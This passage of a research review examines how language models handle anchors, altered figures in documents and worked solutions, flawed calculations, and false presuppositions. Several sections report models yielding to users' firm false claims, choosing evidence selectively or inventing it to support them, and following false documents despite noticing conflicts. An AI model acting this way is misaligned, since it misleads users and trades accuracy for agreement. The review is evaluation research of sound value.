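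Vaccaro plots the index for each specification, not influence against distance, so the demonstration gives no dose-response curve. It does show that a convincing curve would have to be checked across specifications. Each distance appears in 810 of them, and a rise or fall in influence seen with one prompt and one way of delivering the anchor might vanish with another. Some of the spread must also be noise, because each specification covers only one question, and half of the specifications differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

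*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) varies the position of the anchors instead. It starts from Tversky and Kahneman's pair of 10 and 65, which may be in a model's training data, and raises both numbers in steps to 35 and 90, keeping them 55 apart. Small older models such as Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B showed consistent anchoring. But moving the pair changes both numbers' distances from the true answer at once, usually increasing one and decreasing the other, so this design cannot isolate the effect of distance either.

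### Whether reasoning reduces anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared eleven models on a set of questions called SynAnchors. In 60 of the questions, the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number (the anchor), such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity. The researchers selected questions that the models could not answer from memory, and sampled 100 answers from each model after each anchor (30 from Qwen3).

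The two reasoning models had the lowest indices, 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.321 for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode. GPT-4o had 0.340 and Llama-3.2-1B had 0.618. The gap between the reasoning models and GPT-4o is small, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. On a further 40 questions preceded by an irrelevant number, Huang and colleagues found a clear effect in 15% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.8% for GPT-4o, so reasoning gave R1 no advantage there. Their index ignores the direction of the shift, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor by chance counts as anchoring, which inflates the figures for every model.

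An average index of 0.278 could reflect partial reliance across questions, which Bose did not find, or strong reliance on some questions and none on others. Huang and colleagues classed 31.7% of the questions as clearly anchored for DeepSeek-R1. If the index averaged 0.88 on those questions and zero on the rest, the overall mean would still be about 0.28.

The evidence from price negotiations is mixed. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell a product to another, and in some runs told the seller to set an anchor by opening above its target price. The buyer's score is 1 at its target price and 0 at the highest price it should accept. In one case, the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment, and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530 and should have accepted at most $2,244. Without the anchoring instruction, the seller opened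 at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150, a score of 0.13. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, which lowered the buyer's score by 0.42 to −0.29.

This table gives the average cost over 322 negotiations per condition. The reasoning models are o1 and QwQ, and each row pairs the buyer with a seller from the same family (GPT-4o or Qwen2.5).

| Buyer | Cost of the anchor | Cost when warned about the tactic |
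|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that long reasoning mitigates anchoring. The results for QwQ support this conclusion, and comparing QwQ with Qwen2.5 is better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5. But o1's reasoning helped against the anchor only when the model had a warning about the opening price. Without a warning, the anchor worsened o1's prices as much as GPT-4o's, although o1 negotiated better prices overall.

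The instruction to use anchoring may change more than the opening price. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, so the seller probably also conceded less. Part of the cost in the table may therefore come from tougher bargaining.

Asking an ordinary model to think harder has done little to reduce anchoring. According to Jhang's summary, Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models when they asked for a chain of thought or told the model to ignore the hint. When Huang and colleagues asked models to think carefully, the index fell from 0.394 to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 0.463 to 0.470 for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving Qwen another turn to improve its answer raised its index to 0.557. The best method had the model set out its own standard for judging the question before it answered. This lowered the index to 0.305 for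 Llama and 0.344 for Qwen, although it made Qwen more sensitive to irrelevant numbers.

### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Researchers can trace an anchor's influence by running a model on two prompts, with and without the anchor, and copying some of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, the copied part carries the influence. When Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions, the anchor's tokens mattered only in layers before the middle of the network. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, in the sense that it arises before the model has worked out much of the prompt's meaning.

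Owusu and colleagues asked which parts of the network are enough to account for the effect. They measure the influence by m, the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor's option. They then run the prompt without the anchor, keep the activity of a selected set of parts C, and replace everything else with activity from the anchored run. The share of the effect that C accounts for is

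f(C) = [m(C) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(everything kept) − m(nothing kept)]

Selecting connections between components recovered much more of the anchoring effect than selecting whole components. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method for connections recovered 0.915 to 0.971 of the effect, while its counterpart for components recovered 0.602 to 0.714. So there does not seem to be a single "anchoring component" to switch off.

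Low and high anchors affect a model's answers through largely the same connections. About two thirds of the most important 5% of connections were the same for both, and those selected for one direction worked almost as well for the other. The important connections differed more between base and instruction-tuned models. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of that model's connections recovered 0.917 of the effect, but those selected from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.291. The influence is concentrated in early layers in Llama, as Huang and colleagues found, but in middle and late layers in Qwen.

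These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and they answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. In a reasoning model, the anchor can also affect the answer through the chain of thought. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor had little effect. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor. The causation could also run the other way, because a model that knows little about a topic has little to write about except the number in the question.

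## Wrong numbers of different sizes in documents and worked solutions

A model can treat an anchor as irrelevant because it is only a number near a question. A number in a reference document is harder to ignore, since whoever supplies the document expects the model to use it. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used such documents to measure how the size of an error affects how often models adopt it. The six models they tested predate reasoning models and are now obsolete, but few later experiments have varied the size of errors as finely.

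### Altered values in reference documents

For drug dosages, sports records and news, Wu and colleagues multiplied the correct number by ten different factors, some as close to 1 as 0.8 and 1.2. They also moved dates by up to 100 years in either direction, and changed places, like names, to three degrees. Miami, for example, became Fort Lauderdale (slight), the invented Marisole (significant) or Miameme (comical). The standard prompt instructed the model to answer the question using the retrieved text.

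On the olanzapine question, GPT-4o answered as follows:

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the correct dose | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's own answer of 20 mg was wrong, so accepting the document's value improved its answer when the document gave 30 mg and made it worse when the document gave 45 mg. Distance from the model's own answer does not fully explain which values it accepted. The model rejected 12 mg and accepted 45 mg, even though 12 mg is closer to 20 mg both in milligrams and in proportion.

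Another published example shows that an answer far from the listed one can be more plausible. The listed Olympic record for men's 10,000-metre speed skating is about 49 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a document that multiplied this by ten, giving a more believable time of just over 8 minutes. In a tennis question, the document gave a player's name as Sandy Bubbleyumya, and GPT-4o answered with the correct name, Sandy Gumulya. It had named a different player without the document, so it rejected the absurd spelling but still got its answer from the text.

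Across the whole set, models adopted the false value less often the further it was from the correct one. At the same distance, Claude Opus adopted wrong values about 30% less often than GPT-4o. We would expect the same decline with distance from a sensible reasoner, since uptake corresponds to the probability that the source is sound, which also fell with distance in the earlier Bayesian example. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to absolute distances, so their analysis cannot show whether uptake drops suddenly at some distance or whether models treat values that are too high differently from those that are too low.

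The overall level of uptake was high, and it differed greatly between models:

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o made equally good use of correct documents, so the better resistance of Opus to wrong ones did not come from a general reluctance to believe what it read. (Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" for each model that is half the figure in the first column, and do not explain the difference.)

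The three models whose token probabilities were available also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues compared uptake with the probability of the answer each model gave without a document, and found slopes between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a model that was 90% sure of its answer would follow the document 36 percentage points less often than one that was 10% sure, and at the shallowest, 8 points less often.

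The models could have made more use of this information. Wu and colleagues took a model's answers to a question with and without a document, ranked each answer's probability among those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

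### Believable and absurd documents since 2024

Later studies have varied the plausibility of whole documents, which gives a coarser scale than the multipliers but covers claims that are not numbers. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified a model's own answer to a question, then showed it a passage supporting a different one. When a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

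GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. It kept its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The plausible passages came from collections of real disagreements, so changing its answer was not always a factual mistake, but it did go against the instructions.

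Resistance to absurd passages was sometimes a disadvantage. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 did about 31 percentage points worse with implausible passages than with passages it agreed with. Sun and colleagues also found that models relied more on a passage when they had to restate it or write a rationale. Writing more before answering therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model from a false document.

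In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. The tested models then had to use a document in a practical task, such as drafting an official leaflet. They pointed out the false claim in almost all responses when the document was very implausible, but in only about a quarter when it was highly plausible. All five models showed this decline.

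The plausibility ratings came from the tested models themselves, so part of the relationship may be circular. A model that fails to notice a falsehood will rate the document as plausible and also use it without comment. In some cases, however, a model rated a document as fully plausible but still objected when it had to act on it.

Luo and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. In some responses, models told the user about the conflict but still followed the false document. However, every model was much more likely to keep its correct answer when it mentioned the conflict.

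These models and those of 2024 were not tested on a common set of questions, so it is unclear how far the overall level of uptake has changed. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a model with no special method gave wrong answers for 20% of wrong contexts on questions it could answer correctly alone. This is lower than any figure in Wu and colleagues' table, but it comes from a different test. A method called AdaCAD, which strengthens the influence of the context when it conflicts with the model's knowledge, raised the error rate to 70%. The size of a conflict does not show whether the context or the model is wrong, so always pushing the model towards the context does the most damage when the context is false.

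Models can also miss implausible numbers that take a calculation to detect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models estimate a quantity from a workplace discussion in which sources disagreed. In one scenario, a dissenting analyst estimated customer retention from a sample of 2,400 and gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a retention rate of about 75%, that sample should give an interval about 3.5 points wide, so the reported one was more than 50 times too narrow.

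They measured a source's influence much as the anchoring index does:

influence = (model's estimate − consensus) / (source's figure − consensus)

In one case, the analyst's figure was 49%, while the other sources' figures averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's narrow interval was suspicious, but still settled on an estimate of 52 to 55%. The midpoint of that estimate is about 86% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure, since (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) ≈ 0.86.

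Sources influenced the models more when they included valid statistics than when they only described their method. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the retention claim by itself, but in the discussion, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12 to 29% of cases.

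A checklist of the exact statistical tests to run reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39 and that of valid statistics by 0.18, but it increased both for two of the open-weight models. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces general scepticism instead of discernment. That seems too strong for GPT-5.4, for which the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid statistics by 0.04.

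### Checking a colleague's calculation

A model can often judge a drug limit only against its memory, but it can redo a calculation. A model that did so carefully would catch a 2% error as reliably as a 200% one. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, tested twelve models on calculations from medical physics, the field that sets and checks radiation doses. The checking tasks come in two formats:

- A worksheet check gives the inputs and a colleague's numbered steps. The model judges whether the calculation is correct and, if not, names the first wrong step and corrects the result.
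- A result check gives the same inputs but only the colleague's final number, so the model has to work out the quantity itself.

Half of the calculations are correct, and the other half each contain one planted error. In a faulty worksheet, every step after the error follows correctly from it. Most models saw 150 faulty and 150 correct calculations in each format. The table shows how seven of the models did on the worksheets. The last column gives false alarms, which are correct worksheets that the model judged wrong.

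| Model | Caught errors under 5% | Caught errors of 5–20% | Caught errors over 20% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64% | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86% | 87% | 81% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 89% | 99% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 58% | 75% | 61% |

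GPT-6 Luna caught small errors much less often than large ones, but its 64% detection rate for small errors is based on only 22 worksheets (14 caught), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41 to 83%. The detection rate of gpt-oss-120b hardly varied with error size. Mistral Large 3 caught every small error, but this shows little skill because it also rejected two thirds of the correct worksheets.

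GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 91% because they missed two errors, accepting both worksheets that used a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of the 22 °C the protocol requires. This changes the result by 0.68%. Both models rejected the same calculations when they saw only the final number. Reading a colleague's working can evidently lead a model to accept a convention it would not have used itself.

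GPT-6 Luna's detection rate varied with the kind of error as well as its size. In worksheets it missed 11 of 44 omitted factors but only 3 of 58 wrong formulas or quantities. In result checks it caught all 44 omissions. When a factor is omitted, each line can still follow correctly from the incomplete formula, so the checker must know what is missing. Some omissions change a result by only a few per cent, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from the kind of error.

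Hiding the working is not a general remedy. GPT-6 Luna raised false alarms on 12% of correct results, compared with 3% of correct worksheets, and each false alarm on a result came with a wrong correction. Real errors are rarer than the benchmark's 50%. If 1% of calculations were wrong and GPT-6 Luna caught 94.7% of them from the result alone, the share of its alarms that pointed to a real error would be

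(0.01 × 0.947) / (0.01 × 0.947 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 0.07

The other 93% would be false alarms.

### An omission that models accept but would not make

After the main test, Nusrat examined one omission more closely. The calculation sets how much radiation a machine delivers to a point 100 cm from its source. The machine's calibration applies to a point slightly further away, and radiation weakens with the square of distance, so the treated point receives more than the calibration figure suggests. The correction factor is

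((100 + d) / 100)²

where d is the depth in centimetres at which the dose peaks. If d is 1.5, the factor is about 1.03. Leaving it out makes the machine's setting 3.0 to 6.5% too high, depending on the beam.

Nusrat gave six models 20 versions of this calculation, each as a problem to solve, a worksheet to check and a result to check. The models also received correct versions of the worksheets and results. The table gives counts out of 20.

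| Model | Solved the problem correctly | Caught the omission in the worksheet | Caught it from the result | Rejected the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in all its own calculations, so it accepted most worksheets that did the same. In some responses, it stated that this treatment set-up needs no such correction. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own calculations but still accepted 16 of the 20 faulty worksheets, so it often failed to notice when a worksheet left out a factor that it could supply when building the formula itself.

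Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. It caught every faulty worksheet and solved every problem, but when it saw only a colleague's result, it accepted 6 wrong numbers and rejected 6 correct ones. In 5 of those rejections, it proposed the value without the correction. A model that can do a calculation does not always do it the same way when checking a number.

Nusrat chose this omission because several models had missed it in the main test, so the counts show how the failure works but don't measure how common it is. The counts also come from 20 versions of a single calculation.

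### Altered results in supplied reasoning

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested whether reasoning models accept a wrong result at the end of correct working. They took chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 had solved a problem and changed digits in the calculated results, but not the steps. They then put the altered text in a new user message, introduced as the model's previous thinking, rather than prefilling it.

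In one problem, 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, Cui and colleagues raised the product by a million by changing one digit. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the multiplication again and reached the correct last step, adding 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote the altered product, 159,973,389,714,262. The researchers call this "compromising thought".

They score each case by comparing the number of digits they altered, d, with the number of altered digits that the model repeated, f:

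score = d / (2d − f)

The score is 0.5 if the model repeats none of the altered digits and 1 if it repeats them all. On six word problems with one altered digit each, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini averaged 0.50. This means o3-mini repeated none of the altered digits and o1 repeated about a third of them. The test was small, and it was incomplete for DeepSeek-R1, which stopped without an answer on three of the six problems.

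The time spent on the problems fits this difference. On the three problems that DeepSeek-R1 finished, it originally reasoned for 74–150 seconds, but for only 14–18 seconds after reading the altered reasoning. The times for o3-mini rose from 5–21 seconds to 12–28 seconds. A proper check should take longer than solving the problem, because the model also has to compare the two answers.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to ignore its previous thinking because it was wrong lowered its score on the word problems only to 0.83. Starting its reply for it with a rejection of that thinking lowered the score to 0.50.

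In separate arithmetic problems, Cui and colleagues altered between one and six digits, and resistance generally increased with the number of altered digits. They suggest that the size of the discrepancy may explain this. But their example of a model correcting "significant" tampering involves a difference of $3,000 in a total of about $1.15 billion, or 0.0003%. An error that small would not make the total look implausible, and the model found it by adding the numbers again.

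Partial checking can explain why an error is easier to catch when more digits are altered. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recalculates three randomly chosen digits of a 15-digit result. It would have a 20% chance of finding a single altered digit and about an 82% chance of finding at least one of six. The chances would be the same even if all six were at the end of the number, where they hardly change its size.

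Models may also copy the last answer they read without checking it against the steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 82% of commonsense questions correctly when given a sound chain of reasoning. Falsifying the final step, which stated the answer, reduced this to 29%, while falsifying the step before it made no difference. The model could answer only 9% of the questions without the reasoning, so it mostly had to rely on the text. The models in Cui and colleagues' study could solve their problems unaided, so they did not need to copy, but they may still have done so.

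Supplied calculation errors affect larger models less. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a wrong calculation in an intermediate step reduced accuracy by 58% for Ministral 3B, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B.

The size of a wrong intermediate number does not always affect how often the error reaches the answer. Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, by adding 1 to a number in its working, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3. The error carried through to the answer in 6.1%, 5.9% and 8.6% of cases on school-level word problems, and in 68.1%, 66.4% and 64.5% on multistep arithmetic. These rates depended far more on the task than on the size of the error. The three changes can be similar in size, since adding 1 to 2 is already a 50% error, but the result counts against any general rule that models reject larger errors more often.

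### When small errors do more damage than large ones

A rough estimate can catch only large errors. If a model's estimate of a dose is typically off by 10%, a colleague's figure that is 4% too high will look normal, but one that is 40% too high will not. To find the smaller error, the model must repeat the calculation and include any correction the colleague forgot.

Small errors can do less harm on average than large ones even when the checker misses them more often, because a small error usually does less harm if it gets through. The expected harm of an error is the chance that the checker misses it multiplied by the harm it does if missed. GPT-6 Luna missed 36% of the worksheet errors smaller than 5% and 7% of those larger than 20%. If typical errors in these groups were 4% and 30%, and harm were proportional to size, the expected harm would be 0.36 × 4 = 1.4 for a small error and 0.07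 × 30 = 2.1 for a large one.

This balance depends on the model missing some large errors. GPT-6.1 Sol caught all 128 worksheet errors of 5% or more and missed two smaller ones, so only the smaller errors could have done any harm. Similarly, on the olanzapine question, GPT-4o rejected a limit of 300 mg but repeated one of 45 mg, although the 300 mg limit would be far more dangerous.

The harm from a wrong number is not always proportional to the size of the error. An exact multiplication is wrong if even one digit is wrong, and a dose just above a safety limit may matter much more than one just below it. Later calculations can also magnify a small error. If a company has revenue of 102 and costs of 100, its profit is 2, but overstating revenue by 1% raises the calculated profit to about 3, an error of roughly 50%. Small errors can also build up over a long chain of reasoning.

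A small error may occur far more often than a large one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance correction almost every time, so a clinic that used its figures unchecked would give 3 to 6.5% too much radiation in almost every treatment of that type. A mistake in calibrating the machine would affect every patient treated on it until someone measured the beam again.

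## False assumptions in a question, stated more or less firmly

The question "Why did the king abdicate?" assumes that he did. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Users usually give no evidence for it, but they often hint at the answer they would like.

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested whether models give in more often when the user sounds more convinced. They collected 13,056 claims: 10,418 about the contents of Wikipedia articles, from a game that rewarded players for writing tricky ones, 1,945 about health and 693 about scientific findings. Most are clearly true or clearly false, and a few are mixed. Each claim appears at all five levels of the scale. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile (it lies to the west), and its five versions run as follows:

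1. The user asks the model to verify whether the Sphinx lies east of the Nile.
2. The user says that this "has come to my attention" and asks for more about it.
3. The user calls it "widely accepted" and asks for further evidence.
4. The user claims to have found "credible sources" and asks for help with an article confirming it.
5. The user tells the model to compile a comprehensive report confirming it.

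Another model, gpt-oss-20B, classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect). A response to a false claim counts as accurate only if it disagrees.

### Accuracy at each level

Turning reasoning on raised accuracy across all claims by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaged over the five levels of firmness, the reasoning models left between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (gpt-oss-20B) of false claims unchallenged. At the firmest level, they left between 37% (GPT-5 Mini) and 70% (gpt-oss-20B) unchallenged. The models accepted false claims somewhat less often than these figures suggest, because the figures also count neutral responses.

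The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model challenged, with reasoning off and then on. GPT-5 Mini's first figure is for minimal reasoning.

| Model | Neutral | Tentative | Taken for granted | Writing request | Writing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 73 / 79 | 59 / 69 | 48 / 63 | 30 / 50 | 16 / 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75 / 80 | 59 / 71 | 62 / 70 | 41 / 60 | 37 / 55 |
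| Qwen3 32B | 73 / 79 | 64 / 71 | 65 / 68 | 49 / 61 | 47 / 53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79 / 79 | 68 / 71 | 63 / 67 | 51 / 61 | 54 / 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 / 85 | 73 / 78 | 75 / 75 | 74 / 68 | 57 / 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 / 84 | 78 / 79 | 75 / 76 | 62 / 70 | 45 / 59 |

Reasoning mostly helped more when the user was firmer. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 1 point on neutral questions and 14 points on writing demands. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became slightly worse at challenging false claims with reasoning when the user politely asked for an article. Even with reasoning, every model's accuracy fell between the first level of firmness and the last, by 16 to 49 points.

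Firmer wording also made the models agree more often with true claims. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B endorsed 57.5% of true claims at the neutral level and 81.5% at the firmest. This gain nearly offset its losses on false claims, so its overall accuracy barely changed (68.2% to 67.3%). The model agreed more readily but remained about as good at telling true claims from false ones. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20B rose 17 points on true claims but fell 49 points on false ones.

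Every claim appears at every level of firmness, so firmer wording is no evidence that a claim is true. The models had no access to this information, but it is hard to see how any ordinary link between confidence and accuracy could justify a drop as large as gpt-oss-20B's.

### Conviction and requests for support

Most of the decline comes at the last two levels, where the user asks for a piece of writing in favour of the claim instead of asking about it. With reasoning on, the six models lost 8 to 15 points between the neutral question and the one that takes the claim for granted. Over the last two levels, five of them lost another 14 to 34 points, and GPT-5 Mini lost 3.

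The second drop is hard to interpret because a model may write the article without accepting the claim, and the score depends only on the position the response takes. To separate belief from compliance, an experimenter could have a very convinced user ask a plain yes-or-no question, or have a user with no stated opinion ask for the article, but the study includes neither condition.

Both the firmness and the task change at the first drop. The neutral Sphinx question asks for verification, while the tentative one asks for more information. The last step also changes more than firmness. The writing demand about the Sphinx is blunter than the request before it but no longer mentions credible sources, which may be why GPT-5 Mini did slightly better on demands than on requests.

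Grammar can also affect whether a model accepts a false assumption. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß placed false political claims in seven kinds of construction. The GPT model they tested rejected 84% of the claims overall, but accepted them more often after factive verbs, which treat what follows as a fact ("she realised that ..."). A Llama model accepted 50% of the claims and a Mistral model 92%.

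In the five-level experiment, models challenged a false claim somewhat less when the user seemed to believe it, and much less when the user asked for help promoting it. The experiment did not directly test the effect of implausibility, because the Sphinx claim is equally wrong at all five levels.

The comparison between the three sources of claims comes closest to testing plausibility. Averaged over the levels, the reasoning models challenged 59 to 76% of false Wikipedia claims and 61 to 74% of false health claims, but only 33 to 54% of false claims about scientific findings. They also agreed with 85 to 93% of the true scientific claims. Presumably a specialised finding and its opposite are about equally plausible to a model that lacks information about the study. The sources also differ in other ways, such as who wrote the claims and how.

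### Doubts that did not change the answer

To see how reasoning models end up supporting false claims, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failed responses from gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, 30 per model from each of the four non-neutral levels. The model expressed doubt somewhere in its reasoning in 57% of these responses, more often when the user was firmer. In 82% of those doubtful cases, it then made small mistakes while gathering supporting evidence, and later steps built on those mistakes to reach a coherent and confident conclusion.

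In 43% of the failures, the models chose evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, which the researchers call deceptive. Half of the sample came from the two levels at which the user wanted a supportive article, so some of the selectiveness may come from following the user's request. Inventing evidence, which is harder to excuse, happened in about 12% of the failures, almost always at those two levels.

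These figures come only from failures. If the models voiced doubt just as often before correctly rejecting a claim, doubt would be a poor predictor of whether a response will reject it. The researchers suggest that models recover less easily here than in mathematics because factual errors give weaker signals that something has gone wrong. A wrong sum may contradict a later line, but an invented fact about the Nile can be consistent with the rest of the argument.

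### Nonsense in technical language

Models object more readily to absurd claims than to believable ones in documents, but BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, suggests that nonsensical questions are not the easiest for them to reject. Its second version has 100 questions that use real terminology in a sensible-looking structure but make no sense. An invented example is "How far should a bank lower a loan's viscosity before refinancing it?" According to the project's page, *bullshit benchmark*, 40 questions concern software, and finance, law, medicine and physics have 15 each.

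Three judge models sort each response into clear pushback, partial recognition (the model flags a problem but still works with the premise) or acceptance. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports these rates of clear pushback:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| o3 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
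| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the scores varied widely between models of similar general ability. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Size doesn't explain the differences well, since DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5. Anthropic's models improved quite suddenly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, and The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025, before which every model accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability directly, which seems the most natural reading, though only the developers know what they changed.

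Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears in both studies, challenged about three quarters of ordinary false claims that the user took for granted, but clearly rejected only a fifth of the nonsense questions. The comparison is rough, because Arena's figure gives no credit for partial recognition. Still, if less plausible premises were simply easier to catch, the model would have done better on the nonsense questions.

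One explanation is that a false claim about the Sphinx conflicts with a fact the model may have learned, so recalling that fact is enough to reject the claim. But the training data contains no statement that loans lack viscosity. The model has to detect that it has learned no such concept, and the familiar words around it make that less likely. On this view, an absurd premise is harder to reject when it is merely meaningless than when it contradicts something the model has learned, as the comical documents did.

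Models can also make up answers when a question asks about something that does not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on people's own devices on 110 questions, such as ones about the properties of an invented thing. The model made up an answer to 69% of them, while comparable small models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did so for 7 to 26%. The experiment also included 150 answerable questions as a control, to check whether a model scored well only because it tended to refuse questions in general. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of these.

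BullshitBench contains only nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. A methodological critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark rewards a blunt, refusing style as well as the ability to detect nonsense. This is a fair objection to the middle category, because a model that spots the problem and then tries to help with whatever the user might have meant can lose credit. The critique's main statistic, a correlation above 0.95 between models' scores and their agreement with a top scorer's results, is less convincing. A top scorer pushes back on nearly every question, so any model that pushes back often will agree with it almost automatically.

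Models also have trouble with subtle false assumptions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. Five models answered the faulty questions about as confidently as the sound ones. Their confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Asking directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B rated sound questions 0.93 on average and faulty ones 0.84.

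No test covered here moves one assumption in steps from slightly wrong to absurd while keeping the wording and task fixed. *RefusalBench* (2025) comes closest, with false-premise questions at graded intensities, but a higher intensity doesn't mean a more absurd premise. A medium-intensity question asks where a living person was buried, while a high-intensity one assumes that a wall is light because each of its bricks is light, which is an easier mistake to miss.

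### Mathematical problems that have no answer

A mathematical problem can contain the false assumption that it has a solution, and no fact about the world would reveal the error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered elementary school problems to make them unsolvable. Without extra prompting, no model scored above 15% on them. A prompt pressing for correction and an example of another unsolvable problem helped GPT-4.5-Preview considerably, but DeepSeek-R1 still mostly responded as if an answer existed. As the title suggests, one likely cause is that the models recited solutions to familiar problems that resembled the altered ones.

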